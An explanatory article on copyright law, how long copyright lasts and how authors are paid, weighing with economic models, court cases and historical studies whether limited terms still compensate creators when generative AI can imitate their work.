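# Whether copyright's limited terms still pay creators when AI can imitate and remix their work

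## What copyright protects, how long it lasts and who is paid

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying and certain other uses of a creative work, such as a book, a song or a film. It arises automatically when an author writes the work down or records it. It lasts for a limited number of years, called the copyright term, after which the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it without permission. Copyright lets the owner charge for copies and adaptations that others could otherwise make without paying, but how much the author earns depends on sales and on the author's contracts.

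Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request, strains this arrangement. A developer can feed a new novel to an AI model within months of publication. The model can then help anyone imitate the novel's style or put its characters into new stories, while the copyright still has a century left. How much of this the novelist can charge for depends largely on rules that Congress and other legislatures wrote long before the technology existed.

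### The exclusive rights and their limits

Under US law, only the copyright owner may copy the work, distribute copies to the public, perform or display it publicly, and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as translations, sequels and film versions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists these rights, with the performance right for sound recordings limited to digital transmission. The right over derivative works lets a novelist charge a film studio for an adaptation, and fan fiction can infringe it.

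Most countries protect much the same things because they belong to the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty. According to the *Summary of the Berne Convention* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, members must give authors exclusive rights over translation, adaptation, reproduction, broadcasting and public performance. They must also recognise "moral rights", which let authors claim authorship of a work and object to changes that would damage their honour or reputation. Moral rights bring authors little money directly.

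All these rights cover expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds of a work. Section 102(b) of the US statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, withholds protection from any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". So a novelist who invents a school for vampires can stop others from copying the book's sentences, and often its detailed plot and distinctive characters, but not from writing about schools for vampires. Style is also unprotected, so anyone may write short sentences about laconic heroes or paint swirling skies in thick brushstrokes. The first federal act, in 1790, covered only maps, charts and books. Congress has since widened copyright many times by adding kinds of work, such as music and photographs, but has left ideas free. For most of that history, imitating a style well took talent and practice, which probably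 limited the harm to authors from this freedom.

Even copying expression is sometimes lawful without permission. In the United States the main rule is fair use, which courts judge case by case on four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains them roughly as follows:

1. Purpose and character of the use: courts look more kindly on non-commercial uses and on "transformative" ones, which add something new with a further purpose and do not substitute for the original.
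2. Nature of the copyrighted work: borrowing from a novel or a song is harder to defend than borrowing from a technical article or a news item.
3. Amount taken: a large portion counts against the user, and so can a small one if it is the "heart" of the work.
4. Effect on the market: courts ask whether the use harms present or future sales of the original, and whether it would do so if it became widespread.

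US fair use law sets no number of words or percentage of a work that is always safe to copy. European Union law has no equally open-ended test and relies mostly on a list of specific exceptions, including one for automated analysis of text and data.

### How a generative model is made

A developer collects a very large set of works, typically including web pages and digitised books. To train a text model, software shows it passages from this set, has it predict the next words, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, after each error to improve its predictions. The US Copyright Office's chief economist, Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, describes training as a progression from simple word associations to more complex structures. When a user types a request, called a prompt, the model uses those parameters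 to generate its answer. No output corresponds to a single training work, and Lutes reports that researchers had found no practical way to measure what one novel contributes to a model's answers.

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide generative AI production into eight stages, from the original works to the finished output, and show that companies and users make choices with legal consequences throughout. Different people may be responsible at different stages. One firm might assemble the data, another might train the model, and a hobbyist might fine-tune it by training it further on a small chosen set, such as one author's books. Collecting the data involves copying, which is an exclusive right of the copyright holder, even if the output contains none of the author's expression. US courts are still working out when fair use excuses that copying.

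### How long the right lasts

The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights only "for limited Times". Congress has repeatedly lengthened the term, as the dates in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Lifecycle of Copyright* show.

| US act | Term | Longest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 14 years, renewable for 14 | 28 years |
| 1831 | 28 years, renewable for 14 | 42 years |
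| 1909 | 28 years, renewable for 28 | 56 years |
| 1976 | Author's life plus 50 years; 75 years from publication for works made for hire | Depends on the author's lifespan |
| 1998 | Author's life plus 70 years; 95 years from publication for works made for hire | Depends on the author's lifespan |

A work made for hire is usually one that an employee creates as part of the job. Its copyright now lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

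L. Frank Baum published *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in 1900, and it entered the public domain in 1956, after two terms of 28 years. Baum died in 1919, so a term of life plus 70 years would have kept the book in copyright until the end of 1989. A novelist who publishes a book at 35 and dies at 80 now gets a copyright that lasts 115 years, about four times the maximum allowed in 1790. Under the older acts, an owner who failed to renew lost the copyright after the first term. Renewal is no longer required, so every work now gets the full term whether or not anyone still wants to sell it.

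The *1908 Berne Convention*, in KEI's copy, gives a term of life plus 50 years but lets countries keep their own terms. Later revisions made life plus 50 the general minimum, with shorter periods for some works such as photographs. The European Union's *Directive 2006/116/EC* (2006) sets life plus 70 for all member states. Its preamble says the Berne term was meant to cover an author and two generations of descendants, and that 50 years is no longer enough because people live longer. This reason has little to do with encouraging authors to write more books, which is the usual justification for copyright.

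### One book's money

Bransford (2009), then a literary agent, gave a rough breakdown of a $24.95 hardcover. The bookseller keeps about half, $12.48. The publisher keeps $9.98, which pays for editing, printing and marketing. The author's royalty, 10% of the cover price, is about $2.50, of which the agent takes 38 cents, leaving the author $2.12. Prices have risen since, but the proportions are still a fair guide to a traditional hardcover deal.

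Royalty rates often rise with sales. The Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract*, a template from the main US writers' association, gives the author 10% of the list price on the first 5,000 hardcovers, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. At those rates, 20,000 copies of Bransford's $24.95 book would earn about $65,500 in royalties. After the agent's 15%, the author would keep about $55,700 of the $499,000 that readers spent.

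The publisher usually pays part of this up front, as an advance, and subtracts it from later royalties. An author with a $30,000 advance on these terms would receive no more money until the book had sold about 10,500 copies. In *When can writers quit their day job?*, Wood (2026), also a literary agent, calls the advance a loan that royalties pay back, though the author normally keeps the money if the book flops. Many books never "earn out", meaning their royalties never cover the advance. For those books, the advance is all the author earns from that edition, and a longer copyright term adds nothing to it.

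An author's royalty depends on the price it is calculated from as well as the percentage. According to the Independent Publishers Group's *Author Royalties and Discount Creep*, publishers increasingly pay royalties on net sales, the money they receive, rather than on the list price. If the bookseller takes half, a 10% royalty on a $25 hardcover is $1.25 when based on net sales, compared with $2.50 when based on the list price. For ebooks, big publishers typically offer 25% of net sales, and the Authors Guild argues for half, according to Writer Beware's *The Authors Guild's Fair Contract Initiative*.

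### Who holds the right

US law treats copyright as property that an owner can sell whole or in pieces. An author might license hardcover rights to a publisher, sell film rights to a studio and keep the rest. An author can also assign everything. The University of Utah's *How to Negotiate a Publishing Contract* examines a sample contract that makes the publisher the owner of all the rights for the full term, even though the registration carries the author's name. Exclusive licences are more common, but with large publishers they too normally run for the life of the copyright, according to Writer Beware. In either case, the publisher controls the rights in the later decades, and the author receives whatever royalty the contract provides.

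Employees are in an even weaker position because the law treats the employer as the author of a work made for hire. A staff illustrator who draws a character that later earns millions is entitled only to wages, unless the employment contract provides for more. A stronger copyright in that character benefits the illustrator only if it leads the company to pay its illustrators better. Some commissioned freelance work also counts as made for hire.

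In the United States, authors who signed away their rights get one chance to reclaim them. Under section 203 of the statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, an author can end a transfer or licence made since 1978 during a five-year window that opens 35 years after the grant, whatever the contract provides. If the grant covers publishing rights, the window opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after signing, whichever is earlier. A novelist who signed in 1990 and published in 1992 could therefore reclaim the book from 2027, after giving between two and ten years' notice. If the author has died, heirs can use the right. Works made for hire do not qualify, and a studio may continue to exploit a film it made under the old grant, although it needs new permission for a sequel.

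The Authors Guild's template contract now includes a clause that prohibits using the book for AI training without the author's express permission, though the Guild lists it among provisions the industry has not widely adopted. Without such a clause, an author may have to argue with the publisher over who can license the book to an AI developer and who keeps the fee.

### Three meanings of "compensate"

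People who ask whether copyright still compensates creators may have quite different standards in mind.

Economists usually mean enough payment to get the work made. This incentive theory fits well with the Constitution's stated purpose for copyright, "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Lutes sets out the reasoning. Writing a novel costs a great deal once, while copying it costs almost nothing. If anyone may copy it, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of copying, the author never recovers the cost of writing, and some books that readers would gladly have paid for do not get written. An exclusive right lets the owner charge more. But higher prices also shut out some readers and raise costs for later creators who want to build on the work, so on this theory any payment beyond what was needed to get the work made is a waste. Lutes includes in the needed payment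 the income that the author gave up by not doing something else.

A second standard is a fair return for labour, an idea usually traced to John Locke. His *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) argues that people come to own what they mix their labour with, provided they leave enough for others. On this view, a company that profits from an author's work owes the author something even if the author would have written it for free. The theory gives less guidance on how much the company owes, or for how many years. US law follows the theory only partly. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to the listings in a telephone directory, however much effort had gone into compiling them.

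Writers' organisations often have a third standard in mind, that authors should be able to make a living. This is a claim about distributive justice, or what society owes people who do this work, and copyright has never guaranteed them a living. The Authors Guild (2023) surveyed 5,699 US authors and found that full-time authors earned a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022, or $20,000 including teaching, editing and similar work. Wood cites a UK median of £7,000 from books and a 60% fall in professional writers' real income over 20 years.

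Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, distrusts such surveys and cites a reanalysis of the Guild's previous one, in which authors with any book-related income averaged $43,247 in 2017, against a headline figure of $6,080. A few bestsellers pull that average up, so it is not obviously the better guide to a typical career, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which authors are counted. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI cannot explain why the typical author earned so little that year.

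The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same author. Full-time romance writers in the Guild's survey had a median book income of $31,725. Suppose AI-made imitations cost one of them a third of that amount, but she kept publishing at her old pace. By the incentive test, little has gone wrong so far because she is still writing, although other writers might now never start. Under the labour theory, it matters whether the imitations drew on her books or merely competed with them. In either case, she is clearly less able to make a living. AI could also make books cheaper to write. Smaller payments would then be enough to get them written, so an economist might favour weaker copyright just as authors were asking for stronger protection.

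## How much of a work's income a limited term captures

Whether copyright pays enough to get a work made depends partly on whether the work's expected earnings exceed the cost of making it. The length of the copyright matters only as far as it changes those earnings. Extending it beyond the first few decades usually adds very little, because most works earn most of their money early and money that arrives in the distant future is worth little today. Competition from AI reduces earnings mainly in the early years, which every copyright term already covers.

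### When a work is worth making

Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, separated the cost of printing and distributing copies from a fixed "cost of expression", which is the author's time plus the publisher's spending on editing and typesetting. In their model, an author writes a book if expected sales revenue minus the cost of the copies at least equals the cost of expression. Suppose the cost of expression is $60,000 and each copy brings in $10 more than it costs to print and ship. The book is worth writing if the author and publisher expect to sell at least 6,000 copies.

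They have to decide before anyone knows the demand, so income from the successes must also cover the cost of the failures. If one such book in five succeeds and the other four earn nothing, the success has to bring in $300,000 to cover the cost of all five. Without copyright, a rival could wait to see which book succeeded and copy only that one.

Protection also burdens authors. A new novel usually borrows characters, situations and plot details from earlier ones. The more of this material copyright covers, the more a later author must pay for licences, search for owners, or write around what they own. Beyond some level, stronger protection could reduce the number of new works. Every author both borrows and is borrowed from, so Landes and Posner suggest that authors choosing the rules in advance might want a limited right.

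In the model, demand for any one book falls as the number of competing books rises, whether or not the competitors copy anything, so it applies to the kind of competition that AI brings. Landes and Posner also count delay as a natural form of protection, since the original publisher sells alone until copies arrive. They argued in 1989 that faster copying had increased the need for copyright. That argument holds for literal copies, but a quick imitation of a novel's style can take sales without infringing copyright, so extending the term of existing copyright would not restore the lost head start.

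### The present value of a term

A future payment is worth less than the same payment today, because money received today can be invested and the future payment may never come. Economists use a discount rate to convert future income into its present value. At 5% a year, $100 due next year is worth about $95 today.

Take a work whose income starts at $1 a year and fades at a constant rate d. After t years it is earning at a rate of e^(−dt) dollars a year, where e is about 2.718. Discounting at rate r multiplies this by e^(−rt), which gives e^(−(r+d)t). Adding up all the income from publication until the copyright expires after T years gives the present value of the term:

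V(T) = (1 − e^(−(r+d)T)) / (r + d)

If the copyright lasts forever, the second term in the numerator disappears and the value is 1/(r + d). A copyright of T years is therefore worth a fraction 1 − e^(−(r+d)T) of a perpetual one. The table gives this fraction at a discount rate of 5%.

| Copyright term | Income never fades | Income fades 5% a year | Income fades 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 50% | 75% | 88% |
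| 28 years | 75% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 56 years | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 95 years | 99.1% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

If a work's income fades by 10% a year, the 28 years that Congress allowed in 1790 capture nearly all of it. Even if the income never fades, which is the strongest case for a long term, a 95-year term leaves less than 1% uncollected.

The fading rate matters a good deal for short terms. Pollock (2007), in *Forever Minus a Day?*, reports estimates from British music industry data of roughly 3% to 10% a year, and his own calculations for books gave higher rates. These are averages, and some works hardly fade at all. The discount rate matters too. At 2%, a 95-year copyright in a work that never fades captures only 85% of the perpetual value. But 2% is close to what a safe investment might pay, and a new novel is riskier. If the work's income fades by 5% a year, the share rises to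 99.9% even at that low discount rate.

The same calculation gives the value of a US author's right to reclaim a book 35 years after publication. Landes and Posner argue that rights of this sort can backfire, because a publisher that may lose later income will pay less at the start. At a discount rate of 5% and a fading rate of 10%, income after year 35 makes up about 0.5% of a book's value at publication. That is too little to make many publishers cut an advance or to give many authors much to reclaim. For a book whose income never fades, the share is 17%.

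### Adding competition from AI

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't measure AI's effect on sales. A novel initially earns its author and publisher $10,000 a year after the cost of making copies. Its income declines at 10% a year, and the discount rate is 5%. A 28-year copyright is then worth about $65,700, and a perpetual one about $66,700. If creating the book costs $60,000, either term would cover that cost.

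If AI-made imitations take a fifth of the book's income each year from the day of publication, the present value of its copyright falls by 20% whatever the term. The 28-year copyright would then be worth $52,500, which no longer covers the cost. Making it perpetual would add $800. Even if the book's income never faded, making a 95-year copyright perpetual would add less than 1% to its value.

The sooner imitations appear, the more they reduce the value of a copyright. If they appeared ten years after publication, the same 20% loss of yearly income would reduce the value of a perpetual copyright in this book by about 4%, because most of the money would already have come in. If they appeared after two years, the reduction would be 15%. A skilled human imitator needed time to notice a success, write something similar and find a publisher, and AI removes much of that delay.

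AI could also make a book's income fade faster, perhaps because readers who liked it can immediately get new variations on it. If the fading rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the value of a perpetual right would fall 40%, from $66,700 to $40,000. The length of the term would then matter even less, since 14 years would capture 97% of the $40,000.

AI can also lower the cost of creating a work. If it cut the cost of expression from $60,000 to $50,000, the author who had lost a fifth of the income would have reason to write the book after all. In the faster-fading case, the cost would have to fall by a third. But rivals get the same tools, and Landes and Posner's point about competing works applies here too, because more books mean less demand for each. A market could easily end up with more new novels and less income for the typical novelist, and still pass the incentive test.

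Pollock argues that cheaper production generally calls for weaker copyright. When works cost less to make, more of them exist, so each additional work adds less for readers, while restrictions on access apply to more works. His proof depends chiefly on output rising and on falling costs not greatly increasing the value of an additional work. He was writing about cheap cameras, computers and internet distribution. AI has made it easier to produce books in quantity, but Pollock's model assumes works that readers value, so a large number of poor ones would not meaningfully satisfy his condition that output rises. The model also covers unauthorised copies but not lawful imitations that take an author's readers.

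### Twenty more years

In 1998 Congress added 20 years to the terms of both new and existing copyrights. Eric Eldred and others challenged the extension in the Supreme Court, and 17 economists, including five Nobel laureates, supported them in a brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002). The economists, who included Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, disagreed about much else.

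The brief considers an author who lives for 30 years after writing a book. The old term would have lasted 80 years and the new one lasts 100. If the book earns the same amount every year, the added 20 years increase the present value of its income by 0.33% at a 7% discount rate, 1.28% at 5%, and 0.04% at 10%. For a work made for hire, whose term grew from 75 to 95 years, the increase at 7% is 0.47%. The economists regarded even these figures as generous, because most works lose value over time.

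Congress had an even weaker incentive argument for extending copyright in existing works. These had already been written, so the extra income was a windfall. Readers would also pay much sooner, through higher prices for works that were about to become free. The economists calculated that a loss to the public today is 224 times as large in present value as the same loss 80 years from now.

Justice Stephen Breyer took up this reasoning in his dissent in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003). He imagined an author with a 1% chance of writing something that would earn $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years from now. At the economists' discount rate, that prospect is worth less than seven cents today. He also calculated that a 95-year copyright has more than 99.8% of the value of a perpetual one, or 99.996% if income decays by 3.8% a year, the rate at which a sample of older books went out of print.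 He concluded that Congress had in effect made copyright permanent, which the Constitution's words "limited Times" did not allow.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the extension by seven votes to two in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), with Breyer dissenting. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion held that text, history and precedent allow Congress to set the term and to give existing and future copyright owners the same protection, as Congress had done in 1790, 1831, 1909 and 1976. The majority also mentioned longer lives, later parenthood and the advantages of matching the European term, reasons that Breyer's dissent examines and rejects. According to Breyer, the majority thought his objections showed at most that the extension was unwise, not that it was unconstitutional. The Court confirmed that Congress sets the term, but it did not show that 20 more years would encourage anyone to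 write.

### What length would be best

The brief estimates what one particular extension was worth. Choosing the best term also requires estimating what copyright costs the public. Part of this cost is deadweight loss, the benefit lost when someone would pay more than a copy costs to make but less than the owner charges, and so goes without.

Pollock compares the gain from an extra year of copyright with this loss. The extra year brings in some more revenue per work, which encourages some more works. But the revenue comes at the end of the term, after years of fading and discounting. The public, meanwhile, loses free access to a whole year's worth of older works. The longer the term already is, the worse the bargain becomes. In the notation used above, his condition for the best term is approximately

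T = ln[(r + d) / (d × θ)] / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The Greek letter θ is the average deadweight loss per work divided by the benefit from one additional work, adjusted for how strongly output responds to income.

Pollock's main estimate uses a 6% discount rate and 5% fading. He takes the deadweight loss to be 12% of a work's benefit under copyright, drawing on a study of file-sharing among college students. Amazon sales data suggest that an additional book sells about 13% as much as the average one, and he assumes that its benefit to readers is proportional to its sales. Dividing 12% by 13% gives a θ of roughly 0.93. With these values, the formula gives a best term of about 14 years.

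He tried other inputs, and later revised the results in a talk, Pollock (2009), in *How Long Should Copyright Last?*.

| Fading rate | Discount rate | Deadweight loss as share of benefit | Best term, 2007 | Best term, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 5% | 51.5 years | 51.8 years |
| 3.5% | 5% | 7% | 30.1 years | 30.7 years |
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 17.4 years | 18.5 years |
| 6.5% | 7% | 15% | 8.1 years | 10.6 years |
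| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.8 years | 6.5 years |

The published version of *Forever Minus a Day?* (Pollock, 2009) estimates an optimal copyright term of about 15 years, with a 99% confidence interval that extends up to 38 years. The interval reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its structure.

An especially doubtful assumption in Pollock's model is that a 1% rise in income produces 1% more works, a figure he admits he chose because he lacked evidence. His formula would give a best term of about 26 years if output responded twice as strongly, and under three years if it responded half as strongly. His 14-year estimate is therefore too uncertain to base a statute on, but life plus 70 years is far longer than any term the model produces with plausible inputs.

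AI could shorten or lengthen the best term. If it raised the fading rate from 5% to 10%, the best term in Pollock's main case would fall from 14 years to about nine. If cheap tools made output respond more strongly to income, the best term would rise. Neither change would offset an author's lost sales, because the formula is designed to calculate how long the public should accept restrictions in return for new works, not to compensate authors.

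### What happened when terms changed

The best evidence that copyright encourages creation comes from Italian opera. Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to Lombardy and Venetia in 1801, while the other Italian states had none until the 1820s or later. The timing depended on military victories rather than the state of opera, so the comparison is unusually clean. Before the change, composers were paid for delivering an opera but not for repeat performances, and managers could get a score cheaply by bribing a copyist. The new law gave composers exclusive rights for life, and their heirs those rights for another ten years, so composers could charge for repeat performances.

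Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyright and Creativity*, collected data on 2,598 operas from eight Italian states between 1770 and 1900. After Lombardy and Venetia adopted copyright in 1801, their output rose by 2.2 new operas per state per year more than in states without copyright. This was a 157% increase over the earlier average of 1.4. Excluding Milan and Venice, the two great opera centres, the increase was still 66%. Quality seems to have risen as well. The number of operas from Lombardy and Venetia successful enough to enter a standard reference work on notable performances rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 a year.

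The effect was larger where there was more demand. Cities with one suitable theatre increased their output by 122%, and cities with two or more by 182%. This fits Landes and Posner's model, in which copyright's value to an author depends on how much audiences will pay.

Longer terms did not have the same effect. In 1840 Lombardy and Venetia extended copyright from life plus 10 years to life plus 30, and output stayed almost the same, at 5.6 new operas per state each year. After a further extension to life plus 40 in 1865, it fell to 5.1. Giorcelli and Moser regard their estimates of the extensions as weaker evidence than the 1801 comparison. There is no sign that longer copyright encouraged composers, but the decline does not show that it discouraged them, because Italy was unifying at the time and much else was changing.

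Few operas lasted long enough to benefit from a copyright term longer than the composer's life plus 10 years. A composer of average age could expect to live 29 years after a premiere, so life plus 10 meant about 39 years of protection. Theatres were still performing only 4% of the 677 operas from 1781 to 1820 more than 39 years after their premieres. The study therefore compares no copyright with about 39 years of it, and then 39 years with longer terms. It cannot show whether 14 or 20 years would have encouraged composers as well as 39.

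Better pay can also reduce output. Giuseppe Verdi wrote 14 operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and only one in each of the last three decades of the century. Giorcelli and Moser suggest that copyright income let composers spend longer on each piece. Audiences may have gained from this, but someone who only counted new works would conclude that the incentives had failed.

According to Giorcelli and Moser, a 2018 study by Li, MacGarvie and Moser found that longer copyright made British books more expensive, because publishers could sell to the keenest readers at a high price before bringing out cheaper editions. In a related study, MacGarvie and Moser found that stronger copyright increased payments to authors, but that extensions mostly benefited a few stars such as Walter Scott. Longer copyright therefore does more for the publishers of established authors than for someone deciding whether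 to start writing.

Pollock's 2009 talk gives an extreme case from 1817, when Robert Southey could not enforce copyright in his play *Wat Tyler*. A book of its length would normally have cost about ten shillings and had a print run of 500 or 1,000. Pirate editions cost two shillings or less and sold perhaps 60,000 copies. Some of those sales must have come from the scandal, because Southey was by then Poet Laureate and the play was an embarrassingly radical work of his youth. The price difference is still a fair indication of how much copyright could add to the cost of a book.

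US copyright owners once had to renew their copyrights after 28 years to keep them. Renewal cost only a few dollars, yet a study that Akerlof and colleagues cite found that fewer than 15% of owners renewed. Some probably forgot or did not know they had to, so a lapsed copyright was not always a worthless one. Still, if many owners had expected substantial income from the next 28 years, more would have renewed.

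Most renewed works also lost their commercial value. The brief cites a Congressional Research Service sample in which 11% of renewed copyrights in books, 12% in music and 26% in films still had some commercial value in 1998. Multiplying the renewal rate by the figure for books suggests that fewer than 2% of books were still earning money after several decades. Breyer uses a similar estimate of 2% for all copyrights between 55 and 75 years old.

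Surveys of authors' earnings cannot show how a book's income fades, because they add together a year's income from all of an author's books. They do suggest that a long copyright term does not by itself ensure a good income. The Authors Guild found that full-time authors had low incomes in 2022, even though the US copyright term was the longest it had ever been.

### Classics, heirs and publishers

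An average fading rate can hide the few works that sell for generations. In a sample of 1920s books that Pollock discusses, 54% of the bestsellers were still in print 58 years later, compared with 33% of the others. By Breyer's figures, the surviving 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old were earning about $400 million a year, so their owners had strong reasons to want another 20 years of protection.

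Incentives depend more on how valuable the chance of a classic looks at the time of writing. Suppose 98% of books fade at 10% a year, while 2% are classics that start with ten times the income and never fade. At a discount rate of 5%, a 28-year copyright captures 90% of the expected value of a new book, 56 years captures 98%, and 95 years captures 99.7%. So the possibility of a classic is a real argument against a very short term, but a weak argument for going beyond 56 years and a negligible one for going beyond 95.

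Pollock adds that publishers and record companies hold many copyrights at once, so their returns tend towards the average. An individual author cannot spread the risk and should probably discount an uncertain future at a higher rate, which makes distant income worth still less. The income from an extension also goes largely to people whose works have already earned a great deal, so another 20 years of royalties for the Beatles, for example, would be unlikely to produce many new songs.

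Some authors write partly to provide for their families, but Breyer argues that an author who cares about great-grandchildren would do better to put a few dollars in the bank. At the economists' 7% rate, about $67 today would pay for $1,000 a year over the 20 years of the extension for works made for hire. But no ordinary bank account pays 7% above inflation for 75 years. At 3%, the same income would require about $1,600 today, which is more than a few dollars but still small compared with the cost of writing a novel. Someone may reasonably think that an author's descendants deserve the income anyway, but that is an argument about fairness and doesn't depend on whether the prospect of that income led the author to write more.

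Publishers also argue that profits from old books pay for new ones. Akerlof and colleagues answer that a profit-seeking publisher should already be funding every book whose expected return exceeds the cost of capital, borrowing if it lacks the cash. Extra income from old books would not make an unprofitable new book profitable. They allow an exception for an artist without access to finance, but point out that such an artist is unlikely to own a copyright old enough to benefit from the extension.

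This answer is convincing for a film studio and less so for a small press. Banks do not readily lend against an unknown writer's first novel, and a press with a few steady sellers may use the income from them to risk publishing new authors. But for most such presses, those steady sellers will be much less than 75 years old, so they were already earning under the previous term. If AI-made books reduce their sales, the press will have less to spend on first novels now, and extra years at the end of the copyright will not replace that money.

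## What others may do once a copyright expires

Under the copyright bargain, the public gets free use of a work once its term ends. Jenkins and Boyle point out in *Public Domain Day 2025* that community theatres can then screen an old film without a licence, and libraries can put an old book online. Later authors can also build on the work. Percival Everett needed no licence for his novel *James* (2024), which retells *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* from the viewpoint of Jim, who escapes from slavery. Alice Randall had to fight a lawsuit over her similar retelling of *Gone With the Wind*, which stays in copyright until 2032. A district court banned her book before an appeals court lifted the ban.

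US copyrights on works published before 1978 last at most 95 years and run to the end of the calendar year, so works from 1930 entered the public domain on January 1, 2026. Dates differ in other countries. The first Tintin strip has been in the public domain in the United States since 2025, but it is protected in the EU through 2053 because copyright there lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and Tintin's author died in 1983.

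### Mickey Mouse, one feature at a time

When a work's copyright expires, others may use its characters only as they appeared in that work. Disney released *Steamboat Willie* in 1928, so Americans have been free to use that cartoon's version of Mickey since January 2024. This Mickey is black and white, with a long thin tail and no gloves, according to Sierra IP Law's *Steamboat Willie Copyright*. He first wore gloves in *The Opry House* and first spoke in *The Karnival Kid*, according to the Internet Archive's *Welcome to the Public Domain in 2025* (2025). Both cartoons date from 1929, so the gloves and the voice became free to use in January 2025. Nine more cartoons entered the public domain in 2026, according to Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025).

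Disney still owns the original creative expression it added to Mickey in later works, but not trivial variations or generic traits. It can be hard to check whether a later addition is still protected. Popeye, for example, first owed his strength to spinach in a 1931 comic strip, which would normally stay in copyright until the end of 2026. Jenkins and Boyle searched the old records and found no sign that the owner had renewed the strip's copyright after 28 years, so anyone has probably been free to use the spinach for decades.

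The early uses of the 1928 Mickey included a horror-comedy film and a survival game, according to Temple University's *The mouse is out* (2024).

Disney also holds trademarks in Mickey. A trademark is a name, logo or image that identifies a product's maker, and it can last forever if it stays distinctive, as the Harvard law professor Ruth Okediji explained to Michigan Public (2024). Trademark law forbids uses that mislead buyers about who made or sponsored something. A film-maker may therefore put the 1928 Mickey in a new cartoon, and even use his name, if audiences won't think Disney made or sponsored it. The Supreme Court has refused to let trademark owners block the copying that expiry allows, saying that doing so would create "a species of mutant copyright law".

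The law is less clear on merchandise and advertising. In July 2025 Disney sued a Hong Kong jeweller over its "Mickey 1928 Collection", arguing that buyers might think Disney was involved, according to the law firm Spoor & Fisher. The injury law firm Morgan & Morgan asked a Florida court to declare that it could lawfully use *Steamboat Willie* in an advertisement. It dropped the case that November before Disney had responded, as Bloomberg Law's *Injury Firm Drops Steamboat Willie Ad Suit Against Disney* (2025) reports, so the court never ruled.

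### Sherlock Holmes and characters who develop

Arthur Conan Doyle wrote four novels and 56 stories about Sherlock Holmes between 1887 and 1927. By 2014 only the last ten stories were still in US copyright. Leslie Klinger had co-edited a book of new Holmes stories by modern authors, and his publisher had paid Doyle's estate $5,000 for a licence. When he planned a second book, the estate demanded another licence and threatened to keep the book out of Amazon and other shops, so Klinger sued.

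Arthur Conan Doyle's estate argued that Sherlock Holmes was a "complex" character whom Doyle had not finished until the last story, so nobody could use him freely until that story's copyright expired. The appeals court disagreed in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle*. Judge Richard Posner's opinion held that the copyrights on the late stories protected only the original elements Doyle added in them (Posner, 2014). Klinger had to leave out details that first appeared in those stories, such as Holmes's new liking for dogs and Watson's second marriage, but could use everything else.

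The estate also argued that an author who loses copyright in the early version of a character must compete with copiers and so has less reason to keep improving him. Posner accepted that this could happen but called longer protection a "two-edged sword", since it burdens later authors, as he and Landes had argued in 1989. It would also encourage authors to keep reviving old characters to prolong their copyrights rather than invent new ones.

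Even a weak copyright claim can bring in money. If Klinger had published without a licence and lost in court, he could have owed up to $150,000 for each story he had wilfully infringed, so a $5,000 licence was the cheaper choice for most publishers. In a later ruling, quoted by Jenkins and Boyle, Posner called the estate's practice "a form of extortion" and ordered the estate to pay Klinger's legal fees.

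### Whether old books become easier to get

Economists have tested whether the public benefits when copyrights expire mainly by studying books. Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, took a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles that Amazon itself was selling new. The sample included many books old enough to be in the public domain and many recent ones, but few from the middle of the twentieth century. Old classics have many rival editions, which could exaggerate the pattern. Heald divided the public-domain count by four, the median number of editions per title, and the gap remained, according to Downes.ca's *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*.

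The 1998 copyright extension kept books from 1923 onwards in copyright, while those from 1922 stayed in the public domain. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, used this cutoff to compare the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. In 2013 the copyrighted novels had 26 fewer editions each than similar public-domain ones, and public-domain books were about 27% cheaper, according to the American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019). Reimers concluded that the extension had cost readers considerably more than it earned copyright owners. For blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, however, owners gained more than readers lost.

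*Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* (Liebowitz, 2023), however, found that among former bestsellers from 1895 to 1950, copyrighted titles sold better than public-domain ones. In 2004, the average copyrighted title sold 8,799 physical copies and the average public-domain title sold 2,320. The medians were 178 and 7.5. Liebowitz suggests that a publisher with exclusive rights has more reason to promote a book because no rival edition can take the resulting sales.

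He also found that many editions existed only as catalogue entries. Print-on-demand firms list huge numbers of old titles and print a copy only when someone orders one. Of 774 listed editions in his sample, 480 sold nothing in 2004. Reimers's data contained 1,633 editions from two such firms, and only about 30% of them sold even one copy in 13 years. A later comment on her study, also titled *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, reran her model with corrected sales and download figures. It found that copyright had increased the combined benefit to readers and publishers, and that the price difference for new copies was small and not statistically significant.

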